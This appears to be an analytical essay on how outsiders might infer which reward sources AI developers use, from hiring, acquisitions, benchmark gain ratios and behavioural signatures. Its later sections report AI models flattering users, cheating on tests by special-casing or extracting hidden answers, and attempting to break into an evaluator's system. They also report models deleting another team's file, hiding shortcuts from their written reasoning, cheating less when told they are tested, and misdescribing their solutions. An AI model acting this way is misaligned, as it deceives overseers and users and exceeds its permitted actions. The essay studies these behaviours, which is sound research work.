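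| Developer | People it was hiring | Reward source suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Environment builders | Verifier or rubric |
| | "Forward deployed engineers", who work with business customers | Unsorted |
| OpenAI | An in-house human data team | Preference or rubric, or example answers |
| | Forward deployed engineers | Unsorted |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Environment builders | Verifier or rubric |
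| | "AI tutors", since the company's launch | Preference or rubric, or example answers |

Barber and Denain mention the environment builders, and Kourabi and Patel mention the rest. Kourabi and Patel describe purchasing rather than hiring at Google DeepMind. Researchers on different teams there choose their own environments, mainly for coding and computer use, which suggests that the rewards come from verifiers.

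Forward deployed engineers show why a job's duties matter more than its title. Kourabi and Patel presume that Anthropic's forward deployed engineers help customers build custom models, as a similar team does at OpenAI. The job may well involve reinforcement learning, but the rewards would shape one customer's model and would not be part of the reward mix of Claude or GPT unless the developer reused the tasks.

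None of this hiring points clearly to live-use reward, but that is only weak evidence that developers don't use it. A few engineers can build a system that collects reactions from millions of users, while writing tasks and rubrics may take thousands of experts. A developer that relies heavily on both could therefore advertise a hundred jobs for environment builders and two for feedback engineers.

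Much of the human work also never appears on a developer's careers page. 周 reproduces a Mercor advertisement for a bilingual Chinese legal expert at $70 to $80 an hour, for at least 20 hours a week over about two months. The listed duties were to translate, rewrite and organise legal material and to check its terminology. None involved criteria, comparisons or scores, so the advertisement stays unsorted, though it is clearly connected to AI training. Some of Mercor's projects have code names, and the contractors may not know which company the work is for.

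The number of posts can change much faster than a model's training. In November 2025, Mercor suddenly ended Musen, a project involving short videos for Meta, so a count of its contractors from October would have been badly outdated by December. Contractors told *Forbes* that the project's Slack group had more than 5,000 members at one point, and that some were invited to another project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor disputed the reporting and said it had told recruits that the project was temporary.

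Hiring for permanent posts affects models slowly. An engineer who answers an advertisement in January might start in April, have a working system by August and influence a model released in December. The company may also cancel the project or never fill the post. Outsiders could correct for some of this by saving advertisements every month, recording when each one disappears, and checking professional profiles to see whether anyone took the job. If a company suddenly advertised several posts with explicit duties and then filled them, that would be much stronger evidence than one advertisement with a fashionable title.

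### Takeovers and access to feedback

Companies can also buy a reward source or the means to build one. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Riley notes that some researchers expect simulated environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, which would threaten Mercor's main business. The takeover shows that a major supplier expects demand for closed reward to last. It is weaker evidence about any particular laboratory, because Mercor serves so many.

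Buying a software company can also lead to closed reward. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their private code, which the buyers can turn into coding tasks with the method behind SWE-rebench. Private code is especially useful because a model is less likely to have seen the fixes during pretraining. These companies no longer had users, so the buyers can't have wanted them for live feedback.

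SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the most important case for live-use reward. But SpaceX also gained revenue and customers, and the two companies had already worked together on training Grok 4.5 without a merger.

Ownership gives SpaceX more control over who else can learn from Cursor's users. Similar concerns affected the data market after Meta absorbed most of Scale AI. Several laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale because, according to Kourabi and Patel, they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. A developer might therefore buy a company partly to deny rivals that company's data or to protect its own plans, whatever rewards it uses in training.

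SpaceX's next steps will be better evidence than the purchase. If the engineers who ran Composer's live training moved to Grok and new Grok checkpoints reached programmers every few hours, live-use reward would become much more likely. If Cursor's engineers mainly built larger simulations for Grok, the purchase would have increased the closed part of the mix instead.

Partnerships can provide similar access for less money. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with the shopping and payment companies Shopify and Stripe. In principle, a shopping partnership could reward a model for completed sales, but Barber and Denain think it more likely that the companies help build environments and tasks, because they know their own software best.

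Developers may not use all the feedback they have. Google's product managers can study how hundreds of millions of people use its office software. Yet in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel still described training Gemini on this behaviour as a future step that depended mostly on "time and politics" inside the company.

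## What do gains on hard-to-check tasks show?

Benchmark scores reflect the results of training, so they add to the clues that spending and hiring give about its inputs. A verifier can reward code for passing tests but not for being easy to maintain. A developer that relied almost entirely on verifiers should therefore see its models improve fastest on tasks that a program can check. If the models improve just as fast on hard-to-check tasks, the developer may also be using another source of reward.

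### The gain ratio

Percentage points are a poor scale for this comparison. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half of them. Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate

gain ratio = gain in log-odds on hard-to-check tasks ÷ gain in log-odds on checkable tasks

Here is an invented example of a model and its successor:

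| Tasks | Old score | New score | Old odds | New odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 9 | 1.79 |
| Hard-to-check | 40% | 55% | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.61 |

The gain ratio is 0.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 0.34. In percentage points, it would be 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. If a third model repeated the same gains in log-odds, its checkable score would rise from 90% to 98% and its hard-to-check score from 55% to 69%. The ratio in percentage points would then rise to about 1.7 only because scores are capped at 100%, even though it would look like a dramatic change in training.

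Log-odds cannot measure the size of a gain that ends at a perfect score, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports such a gain on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, from 94% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.2.

A single ratio also means little, because it depends on the design of the two benchmarks. If half the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, no model will score above 50%, and the log-odds of its score will stop rising. A ratio is informative when compared with the ratio for an earlier release, or for another developer's model, on the same two benchmarks.

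### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the closest match between a checkable and a hard-to-check task, because it graded the same work by automated tests and by human review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that a correct fix must pass. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them which fixes came from AI.

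The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 68%. Even after this correction, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

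| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

If success falls equally steeply with task length under both graders, growth in the horizon can stand in for the gain in log-odds. From the first model to the last, the test horizon grew 12.5-fold and the maintainers' horizon fourfold, a gain ratio of about 0.55 (ln 4 ÷ ln 12.5). A mix dominated by verifiers would produce roughly this ratio. But the gains are erratic from one model to the next. The maintainers' horizon shrank from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, then doubled with Sonnet 4.5 while the test horizon grew by less than half.

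METR draws no firm conclusion about the trend. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

The gain ratio is also biased here because METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. If maintainers always accept half of the fixes that pass, a rise in the test score from 60% to 90% raises the merge rate from 30% to 45%. The gain ratio is then 0.36, even though the passing code is no better than before. The share of *passing* fixes that maintainers accept would be a cleaner measure of quality.

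In METR's list of reasons for rejection, Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Unit tests don't reward code quality directly, so Anthropic may have used another reward for it, or better example answers.

The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark around the merge decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a model that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Unit tests check whether the code works, other programs check how much of the project it changes, and a language model judges its style.

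One task asks for a single function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer treats this as a blocker, because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere different from the rest.

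### Scores from 2026

A second kind of pair can match GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of hard-to-check work, with FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. In GDPval, models produce work such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and care plans for 44 occupations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and that industry experts compare each result blind with a professional's work. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

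| Models | Checkable benchmark | Hard-to-check benchmark | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3: 40.7% → 47.6% | GDPval: 70.9% → 83.0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3: 47.6% → 51.7% | GDPval: 83.0% → 84.9% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro: 69.2% → 80.0% | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks: 13.4% → 29.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE: 72.7% → 74.1% | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks: 47.5% → 53.3% | 3.2 |
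| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 37.3% → 57.9% | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks: 47.5% → 53.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science: 52.6% → 74.6% | FrontierCode 2.0: 32.4% → 49.1% | 0.72 |

The FrontierCode ratios are approximate because a FrontierCode score is an average of partial marks, not a success rate. Scores from different versions also shouldn't be combined in one series. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs in which the model looked up solutions online, and lists version 2.0 separately.

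Half of these ratios are above 1, compared with a ratio of roughly 0.55 in METR's data from 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence that hard-to-check tasks are catching up, because the benchmarks are different and the choice of benchmark strongly affects the ratio. The two Astra rows compare the same models on the same hard-to-check benchmark, yet one ratio is more than ten times the other because it divides by the gain on DeepSWE, where scores barely moved.

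OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the source of both rows, also reports that the company told Astra in its FrontierCode run that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". Such an instruction can raise the score without any change to the reward. The same problem affects a result in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a benchmark of how code degrades over a long project. At the highest effort level tested for both Astra and Sol, Astra's verbosity was 0.158 and Sol's was 0.376, while the two solved about the same share of tasks. This gap may reflect a reward for concise code or Astra's instructions. Snorkel ran both models in OpenAI's Codex tool, where, according to OpenAI, Astra's standing instructions include similar advice to avoid unnecessary complexity.

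For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the ratio depends less on the choice of benchmark. R&D World (2026) also gives scores on the older SWE-bench Verified, which rose from 88.6% to 95.0%. With these scores, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports FrontierCode scores that more than doubled between the two models. That is a large improvement in work that maintainers would accept, though part of it must come from writing code that works.

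OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that it focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which many GDPval tasks require. This focus partly explains its rise on GDPval. The training behind it could have used rubric or preference reward, but it could equally have used example answers from professionals. The pattern didn't last, as the ratio fell below 1 with the next release (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It would be only 0.36 if FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, were the checkable side.

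The GDPval score rose even more earlier, from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2. More than half of that 32-point rise came from ties, since clear wins rose only from 35.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. The series is hard to extend because OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaces the win rate with a rating from a different version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA.

The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2's rubric score rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. Its Elo score, which is based on head-to-head comparisons between models, rose by 116 points. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so 116 points equal 0.67 in log-odds, more than three times the rubric gain. The two scores also rank models differently, with Opus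 5.5 ahead of Fable 5.2 on Elo but behind it on the rubric.

### Other reasons for a high ratio

Skills that a model learns from verifiers may carry over to tasks that no verifier can grade. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at mathematics. Only some had carried their gains over to other kinds of reasoning and to tasks such as conversation. In a controlled comparison of training on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning transferred better than training on example answers. A developer's model could therefore improve on GDPval without any reward for office work, so a high gain ratio is much weaker evidence of a second reward source.

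Better pretraining also improves performance on both checkable and hard-to-check tasks. Suppose verifiers add 1.2 to a model's log-odds on checkable tasks and 0.1 on hard-to-check ones. If better pretraining adds 0.5 to both, the gain ratio is 0.35 (0.6 ÷ 1.7). If it adds 1.5 to both, the ratio rises to 0.59 (1.6 ÷ 2.7), even though the rewards are the same. This matters especially for 2026, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that year.

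Rubric rewards blur the distinction between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. Each criterion can carry a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A legal memo might get 5 points for citing the right statute, 3 for identifying the main risk and 2 for fitting on two pages. A memo that misses the risk but does the rest gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifier is a rubric with one criterion, such as a match with the known answer. A developer can split a hard-to-check task into many small questions that a language model can answer, and train on it much as it would on code.

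The influence also runs in the other direction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right, and reports work in which combining verifiers and rubrics beat using either alone. According to Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model judges its own answers to open-ended questions against rubrics. Moonshot keeps improving that judgement with results from verifiable tasks, so a verifier for mathematics indirectly affects how the model grades an essay.

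All of these rewards are closed. A developer that never used customer reactions could have the high ratios in the table, so the gain ratio can't distinguish that developer from one with a loop like Cursor's.

Judges' tastes can inflate scores on hard-to-check tasks too. Language models tend to favour text in their own style, and FrontierCode uses one to judge code quality. A developer that trains against a similar grader may raise its score partly by matching the grader's preferred style. Polish can also sway human experts. One GDPval judge praised a GPT-5.2 result for its "surprisingly well designed layout" and mentioned minor errors only afterwards. Preference training can also teach a model to make its work look polished.

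### Gains from random rewards

A higher score in mathematics, on the checkable side of the ratio, doesn't prove that a verifier rewarded correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained small open models with rewards unrelated to correctness, including one assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the results and the debate that followed. Random reward raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

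Clipping is one possible explanation for how a model can learn from coin tosses, even though their pushes up and down should cancel out. It limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 1.2 times the current value, a word with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% at most. A word at 85% never reaches the limit, since 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in a code-like style that worked well on these problems.

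Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In line with this, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable improvement on an uncontaminated benchmark.

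Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's word choices are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. It argues that a prompt can draw out a useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates then happen to reinforce it.

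These experiments used small models, and random rewards probably explain very little of the progress on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder to memorise or solve by habit. But the experiments show that a higher mathematics score is not enough to conclude that a verifier rewarded correct mathematics. The starting model can matter almost as much as the reward, and almost any reward can look effective on a benchmark older than the model.

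### A pattern that would still discriminate

A better comparison would test two releases built on the same pretrained model, using tasks newer than both and the same tools, instructions and effort. Maintainers would review only fixes that pass the tests, without knowing which model wrote them. If they accept a much larger share of the later release's fixes while test scores stay flat, neither better pretraining nor a higher pass rate can be the cause, and rewards from verifiers alone become a less likely explanation.

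Suppose such a rise has a 60% chance of occurring if the developer rewards quality through rubrics, raters or users, and a 20% chance if it uses only verifiers, in which case the rise would have to come from transfer. The likelihood ratio is then 3 in favour of an additional reward source. The ratio between live-use reward and rubric reward, however, might be close to 1, since either could teach a model to write better code.

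An observer could try to distinguish live-use reward from rubric-based reward by looking at which qualities improve. Live-use reward should improve visible quality more than lasting quality, because users react before long-term flaws cause trouble. A maintainer's rubric can also penalise those flaws, such as the split warning message in FrontierCode. Hired raters who only glance at an answer could produce the same pattern as live use, so the observer could also compare tasks that are common among the product's users with equally difficult tasks that are rare. Better results on the common tasks would be evidence of live-use reward, unless the developer had built simulated tasks from the same users' sessions.

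Cursor could measure how strong this pattern is, because it presumably has copies of Composer from before and after live training. If maintainers reviewed code from both without knowing which version wrote it, the results would give outsiders one measured example of how live-use reward affects hard-to-check work.

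## Which behaviours point to a particular reward?

A model's habits, such as flattering users or ending replies with a farewell, can give clues about what its developer rewarded. A *behavioural signature* is a habit that one kind of reward makes more likely than the others do. The best way to find these signatures is to study cases where the reward is already known. Developers have documented a few such cases, often because something went wrong.

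### Thumbs ratings and flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

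A small change in the mix of rewards can reverse what a model learns about a particular question. Suppose, using invented scores, that the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.665. An outsider therefore can't estimate the weight of users' ratings from how much a model flatters.

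It is also uncertain how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It reports no experiment that added the thumbs reward alone and gives no figure for the reward's weight or for the rise in sycophancy. Thumbs ratings weren't new to its training either. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes them as a regular part of how it shapes its models and blames the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

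OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but user approval is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to win it. Only some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence, because it compared versions of a model that differed only in the weight of one reward. The study used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, using a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts.

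Meta then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated four replies, and the training program used the highest-scoring one to update it. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Finally, Meta tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
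|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The farewells arose because Meta's users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had only typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

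Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking when they read the moderate version's replies, but its use of "bye" had almost tripled. Outsiders looking for a signature should therefore count words as well as read transcripts. Under standard statistical assumptions, about 1,300 comparable replies from each version would be enough to detect a rise from 0.72% to 2.0% four times out of five.

The farewells also distinguish live-use reward from preference reward better than flattery does. Hired raters can be as susceptible to flattery as users are, but they have little reason to prefer an answer that ends the conversation early. A behaviour is most informative when it depends on a quirk of one reward signal. Composer's excessive clarifying questions were similarly informative, because they made sense only under a reward that penalised bad edits.

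### Votes and formatting

LMArena ranks models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. LMArena later said that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025).

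In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). One possible explanation is that voters slightly favour answers that look thorough and friendly. A reward model trained on their votes would learn to favour length and emoticons, and reinforcement learning would then produce more of both.

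But LMArena's statement establishes only Meta's goal. Meta could have pursued it by using a preference reward from hired raters, by training on example answers in a popular style, or by making several versions and entering the one people liked most. The Llama 4 case is therefore weaker evidence than the heart experiment, where the reward is public.

Length is also an unreliable sign of training on people's approval. In Meta's heart experiment, the average length of replies changed by 2% or less, because the researchers had made sure their reward model didn't strongly favour long or short replies. A developer can remove a well-known sign like this and still train on the same reward.

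Meta had also released a standard version of Maverick, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare its answers with the experimental model's published ones and see how Meta had customised the model for voters. The episode also shows that a version that appears only in a ranking can be an unreliable guide to the reward mix of a widely used model.

### Goblins and a personality reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

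The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. A general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

OpenAI then compared attempts at the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without those instructions.

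Later training probably spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as example answers, and it found that many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained creature words. That model never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. A habit can thus pass from one model to another through imitation, perhaps even between companies.

An outsider could have discovered the clustering by asking the same questions under each personality, but couldn't have compared the reward scores. OpenAI explained that the reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but didn't specify whether human raters or a language model with a rubric made the judgements behind it.

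Evaluators with access to training data could do this kind of analysis more systematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. As one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, Apollo may be able to use such methods on frontier models.

### Cheating on tests

Training with verifiers should produce a different behaviour, *special-casing*, in which the model writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Special-casing is less useful when a human rater or a grading model reads the code.

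Current models also look for the answers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, METR estimates that Sol can complete tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises to more than 270 hours.

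A model's written reasoning may be more specific evidence. OpenAI has published excerpts of a model's reasoning on an impossible coding task, in which the model discussed what hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch it. A model that mentions hidden tests when nobody else has may well have been graded by them in training, although it could also have read about them in discussions of programming contests.

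Cheating is too common to show whether a developer uses verifiers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation system from an external website. Every large developer also trains on verifiers, so there are no frontier models trained without them to compare against.

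A higher rate of cheating might still indicate a larger share of verifier reward. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a test for cheating in December 2026. The test runs each variant of 25 scenarios five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The results below come from Faisal, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's December 2026 report on the test.

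| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The share of verifier reward alone cannot explain differences this large. Google's two models differ almost eightfold, and Google is very unlikely to have cut its use of verifiers by nearly that much. More likely, some developers have better defences, such as tests that are hard to fool and penalties for trying to fool them. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and also concludes that the details of training matter a lot. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, whose grading it had changed, received about half as many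 flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with test programs. Faisal describes a run in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. An agent might do that because of a badly designed verifier or because it misjudged its instructions.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, in which the rate of reward hacking rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended. Some newer models react strongly to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark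 cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

These results are tentative because peralice ran the tests within a couple of days, but they show how easily an outsider could be misled. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, though Gray Swan gives both models the same score. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had also misdescribed some of its solutions, which at first made peralice suspect that the grader was raising false alarms.

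### Shortcuts missing from the reasoning

Developers often look for cheating in a model's written reasoning. If they also penalise what they find there, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating without mentioning it. Google estimated the effect of this kind of pressure by analysing an existing small training run.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

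- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The fall in suspicious words would then greatly exaggerate any improvement in the model's behaviour.

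In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence in the first run. But the first run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so it doesn't show whether the released Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

Silent cheating has other causes too. Some developers add a KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting too far from the starting model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A model may also write no reasoning before an action, as AISI often found with Claude Opus 4.7.

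Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but Google could have produced that ability without penalising any reasoning. To infer such a penalty, an outsider would need to show that the model omits its shortcuts from its reasoning when nobody has asked it to.

Less visible cheating can therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, partly because OpenAI avoids training against the model's reasoning. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

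### Tests that outsiders could run

All these habits have more than one possible cause, so a useful test changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Signature | Likely source | Other causes | A test an outsider could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users and praising them | Live-use or preference reward | Memory; standing instructions; example answers | Ask the same factual question as users with opposite opinions, with memory off, and count changed answers |
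| Early farewells and fewer follow-up questions | Live-use reward from reactions that users give as they leave | A friendly personality setting; example answers | Count both habits in about 1,300 replies from each of two releases |
| Long, heavily formatted answers with emoticons | Preference reward | A rubric grader that favours length; choosing the most popular of several versions | Compare the ranked version with the public one on identical prompts |
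| Special-casing tests or searching for answers | Verifier | Unclear instructions; imitation of another model's solutions | Include one test that contradicts the instructions, then repeat the task without visible tests |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention | A penalty on written reasoning | A KL penalty; little or no reasoning before an action | Compare actions with the full reasoning, where the developer makes it available |
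| A verbal habit concentrated in one setting | A reward used for that setting | The setting's instructions; fashions in the pretraining data | Ask the same questions in every setting and in successive releases |
| Accepting a worse result now for a better one much later | Long-horizon outcome reward | Long simulated tasks; instructions to maximise profit | Give the same job different end dates without stating a profit goal |

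Evaluators can detect special-casing by giving a model a coding task with a faulty test that conflicts with the instructions, so that no honest program can satisfy both. A model that writes code just to pass the test is responding to the checker. If it follows the instructions once the tests are hidden, it is less likely to have misunderstood the task. Evaluators should use several wordings of the task, none of which mentions a benchmark.

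A rare behaviour can be strong evidence of a particular reward, even though its absence is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that early farewells appear in 10% of models with live-use reward and 1% of the others. Finding them gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of live-use reward, while not finding them gives a ratio of about 0.91 (90% divided by 99%), which hardly changes the odds. If noticeable flattery appears in 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, finding it gives a ratio of only about 1.3.

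Publicly visible signs of a reward also become less informative as developers learn to remove them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A later model that doesn't flatter may have been trained without a reward from users' thumbs ratings, or with the same reward and better checks.

### Rewards that arrive months later

No released model is confirmed to have been trained on a long-horizon outcome reward, such as three months of real profit, so any account of the behaviours this kind of reward would produce is a prediction.

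OpenAI came closest to announcing something similar. In its first account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, it said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would be live-use reward over a long horizon, but a stated plan is weak evidence of how OpenAI trained its later models.

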